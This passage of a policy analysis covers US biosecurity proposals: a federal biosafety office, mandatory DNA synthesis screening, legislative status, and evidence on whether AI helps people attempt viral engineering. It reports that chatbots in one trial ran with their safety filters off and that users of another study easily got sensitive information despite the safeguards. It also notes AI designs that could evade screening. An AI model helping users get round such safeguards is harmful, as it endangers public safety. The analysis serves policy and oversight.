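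The response to a report may also depend on how alarming it is. Snyder and colleagues found that the FBI would investigate possible bioterrorism, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would deal with an active threat to public health. But neither could advise a company on suspicious activity that fell short of helping a terrorist. A DNA maker suspicious of a customer might simply refuse the order, and the customer could then try another company.

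The staff's 2024 paper suggests how the proposed office would handle a DNA order, which the final report does not set out. Every DNA maker based in the United States or shipping there would meet a basic security standard, whoever the customer was. The government would set several levels of concern, and makers could report orders at the lowest level almost automatically. The office could then compare reports across the industry and might notice that the same customer had ordered related pieces from three suppliers. It could advise the maker, or alert the FBI if the pattern looked serious.

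| Question | When the final report came out | Policy of November 2026 | Proposed office, with the staff's 2024 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose orders do the rules cover? | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | All buyers from makers based in or shipping to the United States |
| Who learns of a flagged order? | Anyone the maker chooses to tell | Federal authorities such as the FBI | The office, with law enforcement for serious cases |
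| Who tests the screening? | Mostly the makers themselves | NIST | The office, through joint exercises and stress tests |

The new policy does much of what the commissioners wanted without a new office, so the case for one now rests more on reach and funding. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in very little time. Covering private buyers might not cost much. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends heavily on how likely the analysts think an attack is.

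Evans supports mandatory screening but considers it a small part of a growing problem. Gronvall similarly notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch. An office that only handled screening would miss those methods, which is a good reason for it to oversee laboratories and new tools as well.

### Whether the office could test or restrict AI models

The office would have two tasks that clearly involve AI or algorithms. It could fund machine learning tools for assessing how worrying an unfamiliar sequence or organism is, and it would help other agencies with cybersecurity policies for "biological algorithms and data".

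Machine learning could address the staff's 2024 fear that AI would design DNA that escapes screening. Ordinary screening compares an order with sequences known to be dangerous, so it may miss an AI-designed protein that acts like a toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. A model that predicts what the sequence does might still flag the order.

That kind of prediction is difficult. NSCEB's *Appendices* (2025) describe a "critical gap" in scientists' ability to predict a protein's function, and the $5 billion engineering challenge is partly meant to close it. The commissioners do not mention that the screening tool would also need protection, since a model that can recognize a harmful design might help someone improve one.

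The cybersecurity task is to protect models and data from theft or tampering. Starks (2026) reports in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* on a bill to strengthen this kind of protection for biotechnology and genomic data. Good cybersecurity can keep a thief from copying a dangerous model, but it offers no protection if the developer chooses to publish the model.

The office could probably test some AI models under its power to examine "advanced tools". Many biological AI models are free to download, so its staff could test them without the developer's permission. For a model that a company keeps on its own computers, they would need the company's cooperation, and the commissioners do not propose a power to compel it. If a test revealed a danger, the office could warn the public, advise other agencies or fund a safeguard. It would license laboratories and accredit people,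 but none of its five functions would let it delay a model's release or limit who could use it.

The commissioners came closest to covering AI developers by listing Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked, among the policies the office might consolidate. The order had required companies to tell the government about very large models, with a lower size threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

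A reporting duty would have suited the office well, because staff would have learned from the reports which models to test first. The government has since chosen a looser arrangement. Under the July 2026 research policy, the White House science office convenes an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The agencies in that group have other main jobs, so the arrangement is much like the system the commissioners wanted to replace.

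### The office's share of the budget

Appendix H of the final report gives a five-year cost for each of the 49 recommendations, for a total of $15.142 billion. The office would get $1.04 billion of that, or about $208 million a year.

| Item | Five-year cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to make biology predictably engineerable (4.3b) | $5 billion | 33.0% |
| Biological data and cloud labs (4.1a to 4.1d) | $2.025 billion | 13.4% |
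| Centers for Biotechnology at national laboratories (4.3a) | $1.2 billion | 7.9% |
| Investment fund for technology startups (2.2a) | $1.065 billion | 7.0% |
| Biosafety and biosecurity office (4.4a) | $1.04 billion | 6.9% |
| Everything else | $4.812 billion | 31.8% |

The commissioners took safety seriously. The office is the fourth most expensive of their 49 recommendations, although the engineering challenge would get nearly five times as much money and the data and laboratory program about twice as much. The commissioners also say that Congress "must" create a program of this kind, but only that it "should" fund the engineering challenge.

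The office's budget is also large by the standards of NTI, which works on biosecurity. NTI (2025) recommended that the government spend at least 1 to 2 percent of its biotechnology investment on new ways to make the field safe, or $150 million to $300 million out of $15 billion. The comparison makes the office's budget look somewhat more generous than it is, because the office would also have to inspect laboratories and enforce rules, which NTI's figure does not cover.

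The 6.9 percent figure is only a rough measure of safety spending. Some of the $890 million for NIST under recommendation 4.1b would go to biosafety and biosecurity standards, and the $200 million for intelligence agencies and the $50 million for international norms would also support safety. Counting all three items in full would raise the share to 14.4 percent, which is certainly too high, since most of NIST's work would be on data and manufacturing. On the other hand, the $1.04 billion might partly replace what agencies already spend on programs that the office would take over. Appendix H does not show how much of it would be new, or how much would go to AI.

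A rule's budget also does not show how much it matters. Sixteen of the 49 recommendations would cost the government nothing, including the ban on certain Chinese suppliers, one of the toughest measures in the final report. Requiring developers to test AI models before release would also have cost the government fairly little, because developers would do most of the work, so the commissioners did not leave it out to save money.

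### Promoting and policing the same industry

NSCEB calls the Commerce Department "the logical place" for the office because of its culture of promoting innovation, experience with standards and focus on security. The argument about standards is the most convincing because Commerce includes NIST, which already runs a research program on synthetic DNA, described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. NIST also evaluates AI models, so the office could draw on expertise within its own department. NSCEB lists several bodies that the office should work with, but does not include the AI Safety Institute.

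NIST develops standards and measurements. It is not a regulator, and licensing laboratories takes different skills. Most of the people who know how to inspect a high-containment laboratory work at the CDC and the Agriculture Department, which jointly run the Select Agent Program. The Commerce Department would have to recruit them or build that expertise from scratch, and a badly managed move could leave dangerous laboratories with less supervision for a while.

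The harder problem is that Commerce would promote the industry it regulates. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power after a 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics, including some experts at the AEC's own laboratories, doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Many people no longer trusted the agency to judge the matter fairly. In 1974, Congress voted to abolish the AEC and assign safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

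Commerce's conflict of interest would be milder than the AEC's. The AEC developed reactor technology and had staked its reputation on nuclear power, whereas Commerce does not run a large program of pathogen research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is more like the AEC, since it funds much of the research whose safety it oversees. Moving oversight to Commerce would remove the NIH's conflict, which is an advantage of the commissioners' plan.

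But other recommendations in the final report would worsen Commerce's own conflict of interest. The department would receive the $1.065 billion for the startup investment fund, though a manager from outside government would lead the fund. The department would also create a $120 million center for drug manufacturing and share in an $800 million network of factories. An official deciding whether to suspend a company's license might know that another part of the department had helped fund the company.

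For gene synthesis, the conflict may not matter much, because many companies want to be regulated. Those that screen their orders compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But industry support also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture among the main challenges for screening policy.

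A rule on AI models would be a harder test of Commerce's independence. The AI companies that signed the letter asked for requirements for DNA makers, which would have little effect on the AI companies themselves. Limits on releasing a biological AI model would directly restrict developers, and a department with a mission to promote innovation might be slow to impose them.

Separating the two jobs does not guarantee safety either. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened in 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, and Snyder and colleagues point out that it greatly increased public opposition to new plants. Good regulation would have served the industry as well as the public, but a department under pressure to show growth this year may not act on that.

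### Rival designs

Three months before the commission's final report, Snyder and colleagues proposed in a paper an independent authority that would report to the president and be separate from any agency that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. The commissioners cite the paper in support of creating a new entity, but they leave out the independence that Snyder and colleagues insisted on.

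The authority would regulate all potentially high-risk research in the country, whoever funded it. High-risk laboratories and DNA makers would have to register. Scientists could appeal its decisions to a review board, and the authority could suspend some rules during an outbreak. It would focus on correcting most violations and reserve severe penalties for reckless or deliberate ones.

Snyder and colleagues compare the United States with three countries that have more coherent oversight systems, to show that unified oversight need not hold back science. In 2020, American scientists published 874 papers in biology and health per million people, compared with 1,234 in the United Kingdom, 1,263 in Canada and 2,623 in Switzerland. These figures suggest that a country can have both coherent oversight and productive research. They don't show that better oversight produces more research, since small,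 rich countries often publish a lot with foreign partners. The main regulators in those three countries are responsible for health, food, the environment or workplace safety, and none is a commerce ministry.

Even if the authority were independent of the funding agencies, a president who wanted faster growth could press it to be lenient with industry. Snyder and colleagues would have it publish as much as possible about its reviews, which would at least make such pressure easier to notice.

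NTI's September 2025 proposal is closer to the commissioners' in purpose. NTI supports their call for a new entity but wants an "agile and independent" agency. Its proposal also connects the agency to AI more clearly, by having it coordinate with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. NTI asked Congress to give the center at least $8 million a year, partly to develop safety standards for AI in biology. The commissioners could have added that amount to the office's $208 million without changing their budget much.

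Evans developed the idea further in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). He sets out seven requirements for a new institution and deliberately leaves open where in government it should go. The institution would identify dangers before choosing the tools to address them, because agencies tend to notice only the problems that their existing powers can solve. It would test new rules before applying them widely and revise them regularly, as companies do with software.

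The commissioners' version would have difficulty meeting two of Evans's requirements. He wants the people who identify dangers to be free of "any single sector's undue influence", which is a reason to be cautious about Commerce. He also wants oversight to cover privately funded research, cloud labs and "AI-enabled design pathways", but the commissioners' office would have no clear authority over the last of these. Evans estimates that an agency built to his design could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months, but he does not explain how he got that figure.

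Congress could also choose something smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists options including a board to review risky research, a single legal framework for the existing programs, and waiting to see how current policies work. A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department write the rules for gene synthesis while the White House science office studies whether a new agency is needed. There was draft legislation for Evans's larger agency by the fall of 2026, according to the NC State GES Center's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*.

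All the larger designs would reduce overlap in oversight, a weakness the commissioners do not discuss. When several agencies oversee the same laboratory, one may catch what another misses, and a single budget cut is unlikely to end all oversight. If Congress merged the programs, it would need to protect the new office's funding and let an outside body check its work.

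## Which recommendations became law or policy

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted restrictions on Chinese suppliers and created a biotechnology office in the Pentagon, two of the commission's larger ideas. Most of the others, including government-wide plans for data and a rule requiring every DNA maker to screen its orders, depend on bills that will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Congress has not created the biosafety and biosecurity office. The White House has done more about safety than Congress, though its main orders and plans do not credit the commission.

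### The route through the defense act

A commissioner who sits in Congress can introduce a recommendation as a bill, but few bills pass on their own. The usual alternative is to add it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which lawmakers treat as must-pass. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, and other members propose amendments. Negotiators then agree on a compromise, which both chambers must approve before the president signs it. Lawmakers can drop a provision at any of these stages.

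A provision that survives may still go unfunded, because the defense act only authorizes programs and recommends amounts for them. Separate appropriations laws provide the money, so Congress can create an office that has to find its budget elsewhere.

Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the commission, was the senior Democrat on the House armed services subcommittee for cyber and innovative technologies, which approved four biotechnology provisions as amendments in the summer of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). He said much remained to be done, particularly on matters that "fall under the jurisdiction of other committees." Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who was not on the commission, proposed an amendment on biotechnology training, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it reflected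 the commission's findings.

The BIOSECURE Act took longer to become law. It bars federal agencies and recipients of federal grants or loans from using equipment or services from certain foreign biotechnology companies. Several commissioners applauded when the House passed it as a separate bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. On October 9, 2025, the Senate passed a defense bill that included a revised version. McIntosh (2025) noted in *Senate Passes 2026 NDAA Including BIOSECURE Act Amendment* that the House's defense bill had no such provision. Negotiators kept the core of the Senate's version in the compromise bill. The House approved the compromise 312 to 112 on December 10, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and President Trump signed it that month.

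The 2024 bill named five companies, including WuXi AppTec. The version that became law instead gives the White House budget office a year to publish a list, so the law's effect on American drug makers depends heavily on which companies the office includes. The commission can claim only part of the credit, because the House had passed the bill seven months before the commission's final report recommended a similar ban.

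### The defense acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026

Congress adopted some of the commission's ideas before the commission published its final report. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) traces parts of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 to proposals the commission made in May 2024. The act ordered a pilot program to test AI on biotechnology problems that matter for national security. The program resembles the "sandbox" that commission staff suggested in January 2024, which probably explains why the sandbox is missing from the final report's 49 recommendations.

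Fiscal year 2025 was a bad time to start new military programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that it was the first fiscal year in which the military operated entirely under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps spending at the previous year's level and bars new programs.

The act for fiscal year 2026 was the first that could draw on the final report. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) lists what the Senate Armed Services Committee put in its version. The main item was a Biotechnology Management Office under a senior Pentagon official. The committee also wanted guidelines on the ethical use of biotechnology in the armed forces and a biotechnology strategy. The strategy would cover several of the commission's requests,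 including war games involving biotechnology and a plan for a research challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable".

The final law kept the office, but McGuireWoods Consulting found that Congress gave it no new stream of funding. The commissioners had asked for $5 billion for the research challenge, but the Senate committee only asked the Pentagon for a plan.

The funding tables in the Senate committee's bill contain three additions of $5 million each for "AI-Ready Biological Data" and one of $5 million for an "AIxBio Sandbox", all labeled as NSCEB recommendations. The labels are unusually direct evidence of where the ideas came from. The amounts were small compared with the $157 million the same tables added for one naval research laboratory, or the $890 million over five years that the commissioners had wanted for NIST's work on biological data and standards. The additions were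 only a committee's advice to the lawmakers who control the money.

The biotechnology provisions that passed in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 were mostly about giving the military better access to biotechnology and cutting its dependence on Chinese companies. INSS's *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis from the National Defense University, describes them as reflecting the commission's urgency about China. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) introduces them with the commission's warning that biotechnology is the "next battlefield" between the United States and China.

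### The unfinished act for fiscal year 2027

The next defense act, if it passes, could do considerably more about biological danger. The House committee's version includes two pilot programs that would put parts of the final report into practice at the Defense Department, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). One would support cloud labs, including at least one for biotechnology. The other would monitor wastewater at certain military installations and test a pathogen-agnostic system like the one the commissioners requested outside their 49 recommendations. Khanna's subcommittee added both programs.

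The Senate committee went further than the commissioners on AI. Section 1654 of its bill would require the secretary of defense to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and the department could not buy any model inconsistent with that framework. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists the section among the bill's key provisions but does not connect it to a recommendation, and none of the 49 recommendations is similar.

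This would be a real incentive for a company that wants to sell a chatbot to the Pentagon. It would have much less effect on a university that posts a biological AI model online for anyone to download, because the university isn't selling anything. The section lets the secretary decide how strict the framework is. A loose framework would change little, but a strict one might lead companies to test their models before release, since few would want to maintain a separate, safer model just for the military.

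Section 882 of the same bill would stop certain organizations that work with the Defense Department from giving "sensitive synthetic biology information" to foreign entities of concern. Depending on how officials define that term, it might cover data on dangerous viruses, which the commission's own recommendation on sensitive data would miss. The organizations could still publish the information openly unless officials read the section very broadly.

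House members also tried to use the FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to pass bills that had not passed on their own. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments and matches them to 14 of the commission's 49 recommendations. Commissioners Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna each submitted three of the amendments.

The broadest bill based on the commission's recommendations is the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756 and S. 1387), which members introduced in both chambers soon after the final report came out. It would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office to coordinate research, regulation, training and national security work across the government. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill's purpose as promoting national security, productivity and competitiveness. The office could make safety rules more consistent, but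 unlike the proposed biosafety and biosecurity office, it would not license laboratories or enforce DNA screening.

Three of the amendments concern biological data. Bice's would have the Interior Department collect and sequence the DNA of living things on public lands. Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, proposed a program at NIST to standardize measurements in engineering biology, which would help researchers combine data from different laboratories. Khanna's would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, the category that includes power grids and water supplies. Another of his amendments would do the same for biotechnology factories and laboratories. Starks reported that members of both parties and both chambers introduced legislation with similar aims in September 2026.

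The list leaves out the biosafety and biosecurity office, mandatory DNA screening and the Web of Biological Data. It also shows only the amendments that members submitted. The House leadership decides which amendments get a vote, and many never get one.

The bill then became part of two disputes unrelated to biology. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on July 14 because they opposed the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Eight days later, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached it to a disputed bill on voter identification, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The previous year's act had passed the House by a margin of 200 votes.

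The defense bill was still unfinished on December 3, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap spending bill and other year-end legislation before government funding runs out on December 11, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune said the defense bill was close enough to agreement to pass if it could be attached to other legislation. The section on AI models, the cloud labs and the detection system therefore all depend on a deal about Iran and the budget.

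### Bills on investment and DNA screening

On August 6, 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Biotech Investment National Security Act (S. 5316) (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*). It covers the same subject as recommendation 3.3a, American investment in Chinese biotechnology.

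Two bipartisan bills would extend DNA screening to private buyers. The Senate bill, S. 3741, from January 2026, would also order a study of whether the country needs a new biosecurity agency. Its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31, more than a month after the House passed its defense bill, and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*).

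NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Its version would cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, including resellers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules. NIST would test the screening software against sequences designed by AI, which addresses the commission staff's 2024 fear about designs that escape screening.

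Screening has unusually broad support. Hopkins attributes its momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, backing from the DNA industry and recent biosecurity incidents, but lists congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction among the obstacles. The commission has helped modestly. A two-page brief supporting screening from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, links to the safety section of the commission's final report and to the president's May 2025 order on biological research.

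### What the White House did

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, four weeks after the commission's final report came out. The order does not mention the commission, but its position on DNA screening matches the commission's. It told the White House science office to replace the 2024 screening framework and, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains, to add ways of enforcing the new one.

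The commissioners had just advised against moratoriums on risky research, criticizing them as a blunt tool, but the order imposed one. It stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, in China and other countries of concern. It also paused such research in the United States until the government had a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the White House did not publish it until July 2026, about ten months late. The delay held up scientists whose work was paused, which is the kind of harm the commissioners had warned about.

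The new screening policy came out on November 5, 2026, 18 months after the order and 15 months late. Sam Weiss Evans thought a purpose-built agency would also have needed 18 months to introduce DNA screening. Though late, the policy is stronger than the framework it replaced. New benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to check their staff's purchases.

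NTI points out that a future administration could revise the policy without asking Congress. In 王's account, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that biosafety officers at universities will have much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said in the same account that the country should also spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, whether or not somebody caused it.

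The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has a short biosecurity section with three main measures. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. DNA makers would share information to catch malicious customers, as the commission's staff had suggested in 2024. And NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with security agencies to test advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. The commissioners had not recommended such tests.

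The plan also calls for investment in cloud labs, including for biology, and proposes to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal lands. The second idea is so close to recommendation 4.1c that the plan was probably written with knowledge of the final report, though it does not cite it. In November 2025, an executive order started the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to connect supercomputers, scientific datasets and automated laboratories for training and using AI. Biotechnology is one of its priority fields. The program resembles the Web of Biological Data in purpose but covers many sciences, so biologists will have to compete with physicists and engineers for its support.

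The White House acted on both halves of the final report through general policies on AI and research, which makes it hard to tell how much influence the commission had. Support for DNA screening was growing before the final report, and the previous administration had already written a framework for it. The proposal for federal lands is better evidence of influence because it is unusual.

### The commission's work after April 2025

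In 2024, the commission published separate papers on the risks of AI in biology, data for AI, and gene synthesis security. Its later work has focused more on industry and China. A December 2025 paper, *The Future of US-China Biotechnology Competition*, found China "now surpassing the United States in certain domains of biopharmaceutical innovation", according to slides in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Healthcare in the FY25 NDAA* (2026). Jackson reported in *As U.S.-China biotech race heats up* (2026) that when the commission visited Seattle in August 2026, local companies talked about the gap between research and manufacturing and about keeping up with China. The October 2026 paper that Bergeson described is about fertilizer.

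Some work on AI and misuse continued. Commission officials attended the Federation of American Scientists' January 2026 meeting on AI and biology, and the amendment list shows that the commission was tracking proposals on biological data. But the commission highlighted 21 items in its two June 2026 announcements about the defense bill, from shelf-stable blood to flame-resistant uniforms, and only one, the Senate's section on AI models, names AI. Todd Young's statement in the commission's announcement of that section is about using biotechnology to "supply, fuel, feed, and heal American warfighters" and does not refer to biosecurity.

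The change of emphasis was partly predictable, because the commission's job after April 2025 was to promote its recommendations, most of which concern research, industry and defense. It also had to work with the defense bill, whose supporters want to hear how a technology will help soldiers. But the commission had also recommended a billion-dollar safety office, which its announcements and amendment list for the 2027 act do not mention.

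### Where the main proposals stand

In the table below, "pending" means the measure, or a smaller version of it, is in a bill that Congress has not passed. "Dropped" means the measure is missing from the provisions and amendments the commission listed for the 2027 defense act and from the other bills described above. Congress can enact a measure without funding it.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Link to the commission |
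|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | | |
| Ban on certain Chinese suppliers | Enacted in the 2026 defense act | Recommended it, but the bill came first |
| Biotechnology office in the Pentagon | Enacted, with no new funding stream | The commission's advice |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office (1.1a) | Pending | Bill based on the recommendation |
| Investment fund for technology startups (2.2a) | Pending | Bill based on the recommendation |
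| Centers for manufacturing and scaling up (2.3a, 2.3b) | Pending | Bills based on the recommendations |
| Oversight of investment in Chinese biotechnology (3.3a) | Pending | Similar subject |
| **Data and research** | | |
| Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | Dropped, though the Genesis Mission has a similar purpose | None stated |
| Standards for AI-ready data (4.1b) | Pending at NIST; Senate committee backed $15 million for defense research | Both cite the commission |
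| DNA sequencing on public lands (4.1c) | Pending | Bill based on the recommendation |
| Cloud labs (4.1d) | Pending, as a military pilot | Similar to the recommendation |
| Challenge to make biology engineerable (4.3b) | Pending, as military prizes for biotechnology in general | Similar to the recommendation |
| **Safety** | | |
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers | In force in stages by executive policy; funding uncertain | Similar to part of 4.4a |
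| DNA screening for all buyers | Pending | Similar to part of 4.4a |
| Biosafety and biosecurity office (4.4a) | Dropped, apart from a study in S. 3741 | None stated |
| Pathogen-agnostic detection | Pending, as a military pilot | In the final report, but not a numbered recommendation |
| Biosecurity checks on AI models the Pentagon buys | Pending | Goes beyond the final report |
| Diplomacy on biotechnology and biosecurity (6.1e, 6.2b) | Pending | Bill based on the recommendations |

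### Why Congress has passed so little on safety

Congress has enacted two of the competition measures in the table and none of the safety measures. The gap is smaller than it looks, because most of the competition measures have stalled too, and Congress has not enacted any of the four data and laboratory recommendations in the government-wide form the commissioners wanted. If executive policy is included, DNA screening has progressed further than anything in the data program.

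Committee jurisdiction explains much of which recommendations became law. The armed services committees could easily create the Pentagon's new office because it fell within their jurisdiction. All 13 amendments on the commission's list would give work to civilian agencies or put duties on companies, so they need the agreement of other committees, whatever their subject. DNA screening faces the same difficulty. The BIOSECURE Act also reaches far beyond the military, but negotiators included it even though the House's defense bill had left it out. Enough support from both parties can overcome the delays that jurisdiction causes.

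There is no shortage of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cover them in an appendix of about 15 pages. Congress has also held hearings on the subject, including the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, though its subtitle, "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race", emphasized competition.

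Cost only partly explains which recommendations became law. The ban on Chinese suppliers cost the government almost nothing, while the biosafety and biosecurity office would cost about a billion dollars. But the startup investment fund would cost slightly more than the office, and members still wrote a bill for it and submitted it as an amendment. Requiring private buyers to use screened DNA would cost the government little, and Congress hasn't passed that either.

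Cuts to research may affect whether a policy works more than whether it passes. NIST, for example, would write standards for AI-ready data, and it already has to verify screening software and test suppliers under the November policy. If its budget does not grow, it will probably do one of these jobs less well. The same would be true of the National Science Foundation and the cloud labs. Cuts do not explain why a regulatory bill that needs little federal money has stayed in committee.

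The White House may also have made legislation seem less urgent by acting first. A member of Congress could reasonably wait to see whether the November policy works before extending it to everyone. The argument against waiting is that the policy doesn't cover private buyers.

None of these reasons fully explains the treatment of the safety office. Two commissioners submitted six amendments between them, including one for an agriculture adviser that is not among the 49 recommendations, but none for the office. They may have thought that a new regulator had no chance in a Republican Congress, or that it was too complicated to attach to a defense bill. Either would be a sensible tactical judgment, but it left the commission's largest proposal for preventing harm without a champion in the one bill that was likely to pass.

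## Did the competition argument sharpen or soften concern about catastrophe?

The case for racing China seems to have helped the commissioners present weak biosafety rules as a national security problem. But it also seems to have distracted them from the danger that an American AI model could help someone start a pandemic. How much this distraction matters depends on how dangerous the models are. Most experts thought the risk was low when the final report came out in April 2025, but the evidence has changed a good deal since then.

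### What experts thought in April 2025

Less than four weeks before the final report, the National Academies published their study of AI in the life sciences. Its committee asked how much biological AI models add to what a person could already do, and considered three kinds of misuse:

- Designing a harmful molecule such as a toxin. Existing tools could do this, and some designs might get past DNA screening, but the committee expected any harm to stay local.
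- Making an existing pathogen more harmful. Tools might predict a few relevant features, but they lacked the data to model how a pathogen's many parts interact.
- Designing a virus from scratch. No tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It thought this ability would add more to the risk of a pandemic than any other.

The committee added that a design must be made in a laboratory before it can cause harm, and that AI did not necessarily make this step easier. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute would watch for new datasets and abilities and agree in advance how to respond to each. For example, if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, officials would assess the risk that someone could use it to develop a bioweapon.

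The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short policy brief from April 2025, took a similar view. It said that the present risks "are low" but would rise as AI improved, and suggested three narrow measures to Congress: that the government develop standards for evaluating models, extend its oversight of dual-use research to computer-based and private work, and decide whether some sensitive American datasets needed controlled access. It justified the last measure as a way to stop "adversaries" from creating a pathogen that could cause mass casualties worldwide, using the language of rivalry to argue for a safeguard.

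At least one commissioner, Alexander Titus, knew this evidence well, because he also sat on the National Academies committee. He wrote in his newsletter, The Connected Ideas Project, that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed. A moderate view of the danger was therefore reasonable in April 2025. But both groups of experts wanted the government to start evaluating models while the risk was still low, and the final report does not clearly provide for that.

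### Whether chatbots help beginners

The National Academies mainly studied biological AI models. The best evidence on chatbots comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

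Only four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. The chatbot users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further before they failed. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a very large one is unlikely for models of that time.

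Chatbots helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also answered. The comparison with experts probably overstates the chatbot users' advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with 10 people doing the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks. Still, about 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

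The two studies' results differ partly because a chatbot can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations from Active Site's trial with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They found that the chatbots had also often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

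Active Site's result somewhat supports the commission staff's 2024 view that chatbots added little risk, though the staff had no such trial to rely on. It is much weaker evidence about the models people use today. Even with better advice, a beginner might not get through months of difficult laboratory work, and only another trial with current models would show whether they could.

### Viruses designed by AI

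The ability that most worried the National Academies committee has come closer. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, August 2026) reported the first complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, designed by generative AI. The researchers started from a well-known bacteriophage, ΦX174, and used the biological AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write new versions of its whole genome.

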